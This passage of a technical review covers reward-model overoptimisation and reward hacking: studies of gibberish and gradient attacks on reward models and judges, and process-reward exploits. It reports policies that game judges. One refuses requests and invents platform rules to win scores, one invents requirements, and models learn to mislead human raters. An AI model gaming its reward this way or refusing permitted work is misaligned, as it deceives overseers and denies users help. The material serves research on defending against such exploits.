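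Aouad and colleagues tested that growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. The pattern persisted when noise changed about a third of the preference labels.

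There is strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence that it follows √(log M). A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

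### A plateau or a decline

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the upper limit stays constant, whereas Gao et al. saw the gold reward fall. The results are compatible because the limit applies to the best possible policy, and an actual policy can do much worse.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit. Their proof uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, which is the average score, μ, for a response that appears in none of them. Every policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so raising the proxy reward can't lower the gold reward. The curve levels off when the informative comparisons run out.

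A trained reward model has no such guarantee. It has to extrapolate to responses unlike those in its data and may give some of them high scores without good reason. A stronger search finds more of these responses and selects them over better ones. In this account, the gains stop because the data is limited, and the gold reward then falls because some high scores are unjustified. Reducing scores where the reward model is uncertain, for example where several reward models disagree, could therefore turn the decline into something closer to a plateau.

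The experiments in the 2026 paper don't test this, because they record each curve's peak but nothing after it. They also use the gold model to find the peak, so a developer without gold scores would need another way to decide when to stop.

### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. They call an outcome catastrophic if the agent's average true reward falls below a threshold that an agent acting at random would meet. The danger in their model comes from the agent's competence. For example, a very capable robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange its surroundings in ways nobody wants, whereas a robot with random controls falls over and does little harm.

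Their main theorem states that a safe proxy needs at least

(1/q) × D bits of information about the true reward.

Here q is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin whose probability of heads equals the safety threshold and one whose probability of heads is close to the reward from pursuing a random goal. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in the largest dataset of the 2026 scaling study.

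The theorem assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of all the others, so an agent can't learn about one outcome's reward from another's. Reward models are useful because they can generalise between outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the information required for a safe reward would still be enormous. But their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each of 1,000 outcomes in a group instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one was attainable would be about one in 1,000, and the information required would fall about a thousandfold. The information required in practice therefore depends on how well reward models generalise, which the theorem doesn't establish.

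The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, and for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy reward and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. This result matches the rising part of the curves that Gao et al. measured, but it doesn't provide a way to find the right level of pressure.

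### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the score gives

score = β × log(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt.

Here π₀ and π are the response's probabilities under the starting policy and the new one. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The constant cancels because the loss uses only the difference between two scores, which leaves

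loss = −log σ(β × log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and training doesn't need new samples or reinforcement learning. The related methods IPO and SLiC apply other loss functions to the same difference.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using all three methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Models with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to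 the decline, and its largest model showed little or none.

The formula that Gao et al. found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. But a formula with the same form as the best-of-n one fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which is right.

Fitting the comparisons doesn't determine how the policy behaves. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons. One person chose the first response over the second, and another chose the second over the first. If the starting policy gives these two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each 50% achieves this, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to the third response, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest equally between the first two. In a small artificial task, Rafailov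 and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto responses outside the data.

Training statistics were of little use for detecting overoptimisation. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy on comparisons correlated much with the win rate. For IPO, accuracy correlated weakly with win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size, so a developer could not have used accuracy to choose the best point to stop training.

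## How reward models, LLM judges and human raters fail under pressure

Few developers have the resources to measure a full curve of gold reward for every candidate reward model, so they usually compare reward models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of responses with a known ranking. Nobody has optimised those responses against the reward model under test, so a benchmark score is closer to natural accuracy than to robust accuracy.

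### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses and is marked right only if the single correct response has the highest score, so guessing would average 25%. The last column of the table shows the best reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and averages 84.1.

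| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer | Basis for the labels | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | Agreement between two language models | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program that checks the rule | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | A correct solution | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
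| Safety | 450 | Refusing or helping, whichever is appropriate | Written criteria and human labels | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the actual question | Wrong answers written for an altered question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer over any wrong one, with little preference among correct ones | Manual check | 81.2 |

Some labels are more reliable than others. A program can check whether an answer contains the letter "u", but an answer with a factual error would be labelled correct if both language models missed the error. LLM judges did no better overall than the best reward models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5, although it led in maths with 89.8.

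Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench (2024), where the best exceed 95%. Part of their success on the first RewardBench came from quirks of its data. In its maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer", so a model can pick the correct solution by its format without judging its quality. When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%.

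The format swap is one of 28 changes that Wu and colleagues made to the first RewardBench, all designed to leave the better response better. Some imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, and speech turned into text. Others are more contrived, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of a response, or a comment reading "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. All ten of the leading reward models and LLM judges they tested lost accuracy, and some changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven that output a score directly, the model that was most accurate on the original data was no longer the most accurate on 18 of the 28 changed versions.

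The researchers also trained their own reward model in the standard way. The table shows its accuracy on the four parts of the benchmark, with the drops in percentage points.

| Part | Original | After the changes | Drop from paraphrasing | Drop from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
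| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Outside safety, paraphrasing lowered accuracy much less than the other changes did, so the averages overstate how much accuracy depends on wording alone. They also use the original labels, which are correct only if each change preserved the ranking. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. But they chose all the changes in advance and did not tailor any to a particular reward model, so searching for the most damaging change to each response would probably lower accuracy further.

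### Predicting the trained policy

A developer who picks a reward model from a leaderboard assumes that a higher score will lead to a better policy. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 14 reward models for maths in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They chose maths because the correctness of the final answer can serve as the gold reward.

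For each of 500 problems, a policy wrote 1,024 solutions. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of n solutions, for n up to 1,024, and recorded how the proxy reward and the gold reward changed. They fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to both curves and defined the degree of overoptimisation as

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

If the area under the gold curve is 2 and the area between the curves is 0.5, γ is 0.25. A reward model whose scores tracked correctness perfectly would have a γ of zero. In these experiments, γ was closely related to the quality of the final policy under both best-of-64 sampling and reinforcement learning. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small benchmark that would predict γ.

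They compared 16 designs, which differed in the source and number of correct and wrong solutions. The table shows four of them. The last column gives r², the share of the variation in γ across reward models that the benchmark score explains.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
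| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row shows the design of the maths problems in the original RewardBench, and its scores give almost no information about overoptimisation. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart by length without checking any maths. Varied solutions from several models remove that shortcut and are more like what a reward model has to score when a policy trains against it.

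The benchmark design that best predicted γ was not the best at predicting the final policy's results. A design that explained about 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in the results of reinforcement learning, while another explained more than 83% of the latter. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law and advise against tuning a benchmark to match γ as closely as possible. These figures come from only 14 reward models, and the benchmarks used the same 500 problems as the measurement of γ, so the highest r² values are probably inflated.

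RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 performance well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and the correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. However, best-of-16 moves the policy by only 1.84 nats. The reward model selects among responses the policy already writes, which is much like what the benchmark tests.

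In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a higher benchmark score did not reliably lead to a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO reached 60.3. Reward models that suited the policy all brought it to about the DPO level, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. When the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, the policy often failed to improve, even if the reward model had one of the highest scores. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

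*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it, and equally accurate reward models led to different policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, therefore built a benchmark to predict the results of training, using a mixture of human preferences and problems with checkable answers. Such a benchmark can save developers from training a policy with every candidate reward model, but its predictions are based on past training runs and may fail when a policy finds a new exploit.

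### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 can give its highest scores to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found such text using a four-step reinforcement learning loop.

1. A language model, acting as the attacker, writes a response to a prompt.
2. A fixed rule replaces every token with another, which turns the response into gibberish.
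3. The reward model scores the gibberish as an answer to the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker to raise that score, without a KL penalty.

The researchers tried two replacement rules. A language model represents each token as a number, and different families of models number their tokens differently. One rule takes the attacker's token numbers and looks them up in the reward model's token list. The other shuffles the token list once at random and uses the same shuffle throughout. Both rules let the search start far from ordinary language, with text a policy would rarely produce by itself. An earlier attack, Adv-RM, also used reinforcement learning but kept its responses readable.

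After training on 10,000 prompts, the attacker wrote eight responses to each of 100 new ones. The table shows the mean scores from two reward models, which use different scales, and how often a response beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The Llama-based reward model led RewardBench 2.

| Responses | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: beat GPT-5 |
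|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, wrong list | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, shuffled list | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

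The reward model correctly gives low scores to almost all gibberish, and the search found rare exceptions. Random tokens scored badly, so the model doesn't give high scores to everything unlike its training data. The untrained attacker's shuffled responses also scored badly, with a mean of −18.2 and a success rate of 1.1%, so the shuffle alone doesn't explain the high scores either. But uniformly random tokens contain hardly any repetition, and the winning responses contain a lot, so the comparison doesn't show whether some simple repetitive pattern would score as well without a search.

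The exceptions can also be very specific. When Zhang and colleagues cut the wrong-list responses short, their mean score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048. Scoring a sample of random text, as Kwa and colleagues did to study the tails of reward models, would probably miss such a jump.

No one rated the responses in this experiment; GPT-5's answers served as the standard. The conclusion assumes only that a coherent answer is better than gibberish, so the ground truth is unusually secure. It is less clear how much the result matters for ordinary training, because a policy normally starts out producing fluent text and a KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. Like the fooling images that evolutionary algorithms produced for image classifiers, the gibberish shows that confident errors exist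 far from normal inputs, but not that a policy would find them.

### Process reward models under three levels of pressure

Process reward models score each step of a solution, which should make it harder for a policy to earn a high reward with bad reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues applied three levels of pressure to such models. The gradient attack and the training runs described at the start come from their study.

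At the lowest level of pressure, GPT-4o edited maths solutions in eight ways, without optimising the edits. Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering a solution changed the mean score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Edits that broke the logic had a larger effect, but Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B missed much of the bad reasoning that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, the mean score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. When a step contained a false assumption, it fell by 0.78 for Qwen and only 0.15 for Skywork.

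The next level used gradient search to find 100 tokens that raise the score of flawed solutions. The smaller Skywork scorer, with 1.5 billion weights, was highly vulnerable. The tokens raised its mean score for eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens raised its score for eight solutions to other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Many of them were connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The search raised the 7-billion-weight Skywork scorer's score from 0.29 to 0.35 at best, and the Qwen scorer's mean score fell.

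Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion weights on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, using only the process reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. That policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

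The way the Qwen scorer combines its step scores helps to explain both its strength and its weakness. The score for a whole solution is the lowest score of any step. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this protects it from inserted tokens, because tokens that raise one step's score tend to lower another's. But it also means that adding a step can never raise the total:

min(0.98, 0.95, 0.60) = 0.60, while min(0.98) = 0.98.

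A policy that can't solve the problem does best by writing a single harmless step and stopping. The rule that probably defeated the gradient attack also made this exploit possible.

The Qwen scorer's resistance to the gradient attack is also weaker evidence than it looks. The search used only eight solutions and ended with a lower score than it started with, so the optimisation failed. Better tokens may exist, and gradient masking could have hidden them.

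To find out what the policy had learned from the Skywork scorer, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the maths. The mean score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which must have come from style. The other 57% can't all reflect better maths, since accuracy on the training problems had barely moved. The drop is also far larger than the effect of rewording ordinary solutions in the first test. The two tests used different sizes of the Skywork scorer, but the contrast suggests a scorer can seem insensitive to style until a policy starts to optimise for it.

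The ground truth was the official answers to the competition problems, so a persuasive but wrong solution could not pass as correct. The design's weakness is that the problems were too hard for the policy. It solved almost none of them before training, so its accuracy had little room to fall and perhaps little chance of improving. On easier problems, some of the increase in reward might have come from better solutions.

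### Trivial answers

Other scorers also reward responses with no content. According to Zhang and colleagues, adding a word such as "Solution", or even a single colon, can make an LLM judge give a high score regardless of the answer's quality. They cite Raina and colleagues (2024) and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They also mention a 2024 study in which a trivial model did well on automatic benchmarks by outputting text that disrupted the judge's template. In a 2025 study they mention, empty characters exposed weaknesses in verifiers, the models that check answers to maths problems during training.

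These cases are clearly errors, because a colon can't be the solution to a problem. They may matter more for training than the gibberish does, since a policy can reach them more easily. As shown earlier, making a response certain takes log(1/q) nats of KL divergence, where q is its starting probability. If a policy initially replied with a single colon once in 10,000 times, always doing so would take 9.2 nats. If it initially gave each token of a particular 2,048-token piece of gibberish a probability of one in 100,000, always writing that gibberish would take about 23,600 nats. A KL penalty is therefore a much stronger defence against long gibberish than against a short trivial answer.

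### Judges that reason first

Judges that reason before giving a score should be harder to fool, and they usually do better on fixed tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a policy trains against such judges. The researchers followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, which were on a scale from 0 to 9.

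Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to give the same score. The researchers trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold judge to score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. In the table, agreement with the gold judge is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

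| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimisation |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a grading guide from the gold judge | 89.7 | Overoptimisation |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Overoptimisation |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High gold scores |

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of responses did not predict the outcome of training against it. The judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimisation, while the one with the lowest led to high gold scores. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed overoptimisation, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Reasoning judges trained on shorter explanations, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, led to weaker policies.

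When policies were trained with the reasoning judges, the gold reward rose along with the proxy reward, which is the usual standard for success. The gold reward rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the responses of one of the best-scoring policies, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and found that it earned its high scores by refusing requests and justifying the refusals. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade it to write essays. It then added a marker to suggest that the response had ended, praised its refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 responses that the researchers inspected.

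The gold judge accepted these refusals even though its instructions warned against such tricks, because the researchers had seen similar ones in preliminary tests. Adding warnings about this specific strategy did not help. The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, just below the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored only 39.1%.

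A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its responses invented requirements and fulfilled them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the user's request and to mark the other response down for ignoring them. Both policies started from the same Llama model. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so not every policy will find such an effective strategy.

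The imitation stage may explain why the policies also deceived the gold judge. A training judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge probably makes many of the same errors. When a policy exploits a shared error, the gold reward rises instead of falling and revealing the problem, as it does when only the training judge makes the error. This explanation would fit the result for the judges without the imitation stage, whose errors the gold judge could still detect. It remains an inference, because the study did not measure which errors the judges shared.

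The study therefore used another model's ratings as ground truth, and those ratings were wrong about the policies that scored highest. A developer who saw only the gold-reward curve would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem. People discovered the error only by reading the responses.

### Human raters

People can easily recognise gibberish, a lone colon or a bogus refusal, but they are much less reliable at spotting a wrong response that looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who judge it. Zhang and colleagues cite it alongside work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as evidence that reward models can favour responses that seem correct over ones that are correct.

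A rater's approval rate can rise even when accuracy stays the same or falls. Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly, and a rater approves every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the rater approves half of them, approval rises to 80% with no change in accuracy. Even if accuracy fell to 50%, approval would be 75%, still above the original 68%.

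Raters can approve a wrong answer because it is convincing, and their approvals alone don't show when this has happened. Finding these errors requires a ground truth that doesn't depend on how convincing an answer is, such as an official solution or a program's test results. Without one, the errors also carry over into reward models. If people consistently choose a persuasive wrong answer, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score it higher, and a benchmark labelled by the same people counts that as correct.

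The failures in the 2026 experiments were easy to see once somebody looked, so reading a sample of a policy's responses is a valuable check that takes little effort. But it depends on the reader's ability to spot mistakes, which is weakest on the difficult tasks where developers most need help with judging.

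## Making reward models harder to exploit

Reading a policy's responses can reveal an exploit, but someone still has to repair the reward model or keep the policy away from the error. The remedy depends on the cause. Some errors come from random variation in the training of a single reward model. Others come from gaps in its data, from its loss or from the features it relies on. All of these errors matter more as the policy's responses become less like the ones people judged.

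### Ensembles

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons make somewhat different errors, because each starts from a different random output layer and trains on the data in a different random order. An ensemble scores each response with several such models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

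The table applies these rules to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −4.82 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 5.0, 4.9, 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.00 |

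The mean prefers the bad answer that fools one model to the good answer, while the other two rules reject it. No rule catches the answer that fools all five. To see why, write each model's score as

score = gold reward + shared error + own error.

The gold reward and the shared error are the same for every member of an ensemble, so they don't affect the variance of the scores. Disagreement therefore measures only the members' own errors. Adding members averages those out but does not reduce the shared error. Members usually have the same training data and the same pretrained model, so shared errors are likely. If the people who made the comparisons favoured long answers, for example, every member will learn to favour them too. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one member does not overrate the response.

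Coste and colleagues used Gao et al.'s gold-model design but flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the scores of five reward models, each with 44 million weights, and used best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. Using the lowest of the five scores, or the mean with a penalty for variance, did not lead to overoptimisation, and the final gold reward was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Using the plain mean did lead to overoptimisation with these noisy labels.

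Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't prevent it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the gold reward.

According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), this and later work, including a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, shows that ensembles slow reward hacking (a policy's exploitation of errors in its reward) but do not prevent it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on responses optimised to cause disagreement. A penalty on disagreement may therefore add mostly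 noise until the policy starts producing unusual responses.

### Adversarial training with a second reward model

In adversarial training for image classifiers, attacked images keep their original labels. But a reward model needs examples of bad responses that it overrates, which requires a way to establish that they are bad. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, avoids paying people to do this by relying on low scores from another reward model.

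1. Choose a target reward model and a reference reward model, and rescale the scores of each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the controlled experiments, the two differ only in the order of their training data.
2. Train an attacking policy with reinforcement learning. If the target scores a response above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is the target's score minus λ times the reference's score, with λ between 8 and 12. Otherwise, the reward is the target's score minus a large constant.
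3. Keep the responses that pass the threshold and for which the difference in step 2 is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its usual value.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary response that the target scores above average. Label the ordinary response "chosen" and the attack "rejected".
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. In the experiments, the attack stopped working after two rounds.

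The large λ matters because disagreement between the two models isn't by itself evidence that a response is poor. Scores of 6 and 3 disagree, but both are high. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.5 from the target and −2 from the reference gives the attacker a reward of 21.5, while one that scores 1.5 from both gives −13.5. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

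They also attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, and four people judged 50 examples from each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the response that people considered worse. The table compares Adv-RM with TextFooler, the word-substitution attack described earlier, and with a policy trained for three times the optimal time.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | TextFooler | Overoptimised policy |
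|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The exploits differed between the models. The Skywork model overrated responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model overrated responses without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

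The gap between Adv-RM and TextFooler is partly due to the test, which requires an attack to make a response worse. TextFooler's edits rarely do this because they are designed to preserve a text's meaning. The results also depend heavily on the judge. Adv-RM's success rate against the 70-billion-weight model was 83% with human judges but 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the attacks may fool LLM judges as well.

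Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for longer. The paper's headline result is that reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps without reward hacking, though its detailed results on real preference data range from two to three times. In the experiments with a gold model, the best gold reward was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. The main benefit was that gold reward fell less after its peak, so stopping training late does less harm. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%.

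The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial examples, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that using more causes overfitting because the examples are too similar.

Like an ensemble, Adv-RM misses errors that its reward models share. If the target and the reference both overrate a bad response, the attacker loses reward for writing it, so the search moves away from shared errors. The repaired model may keep all of them.

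### Which training transfers to which attacks

Tamber and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of attack protects a model against others. They studied reward models alongside two kinds of search model that score how relevant a passage is to a query. Three of their training methods alter a response with a single edit and add this penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = w × max(0, R(edited) − R(original))².

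Here w is a weight. An edit that raises a score from 1.0 to 1.6 adds a penalty of 0.36w, and an edit that lowers the score adds none. The edits are simple changes to characters and words, token swaps chosen with HotFlip's gradient estimate, or inserted sentences on an unrelated subject. Another method applies PGD to the token embeddings. Paraphrase training instead penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. Combined training uses all of these methods except paraphrase training.

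The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a reward model with 3 billion weights, at medium training strength. For the three editing attacks, the number in brackets is the average number of steps, with a failed attack counted as 512. In the contextual-swap attack, a language model proposes replacement words that fit the sentence.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Contextual swaps | Inserted sentence |
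|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
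| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on either kind of edit helped against the other but did little against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that weakness, but gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 92% of the time. Combined training did best overall, probably because each method protects against attacks that another misses. A reward model can learn to ignore an irrelevant sentence without changing how it reacts to a misspelt word. Combined training only slightly reduced ordinary accuracy, which averaged 62.9% on two benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training.

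None of the methods trained on contextual swaps, and attacks using them still succeeded at least 96% of the time against every version, though combined training raised the average number of steps needed from 49 to 83.

Training on inserted sentences made reward models harder to attack with simple edits, but it made one of the search models slightly easier to attack that way. Developers therefore can't assume that a defence which transfers well to other attacks in one type of scorer will do so in another.

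The weak result for paraphrases seems to conflict with findings by Wu and colleagues. They trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the accuracy lost when RewardBench's hard chat questions were transformed. The training also helped with changes other than paraphrasing, and policies trained with these models won up to 59% of comparisons against policies trained with a standard reward model. But Wu and colleagues fixed their changes in advance, whereas Tamber and colleagues optimised their edits against each model. Paraphrase training may remove many common errors and still leave enough rare ones for a search to find.

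Tamber and colleagues also trained policies with 8 billion weights against ordinary and combined-trained reward models of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, compared the policies' responses. With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, it picked the response of the policy trained against the combined-trained reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the other policy's response in 39.9%, and the rest were ties. At β = 0.01, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The policies trained against combined-trained reward models also stayed closer to the starting policy.

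The reward model with stronger adversarial training fitted ordinary comparisons worse than the undefended one but still produced a better policy. This supports the earlier finding that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. However, the gains are modest and were measured by only one LLM judge, which can share the reward model's errors.

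### Changing the loss

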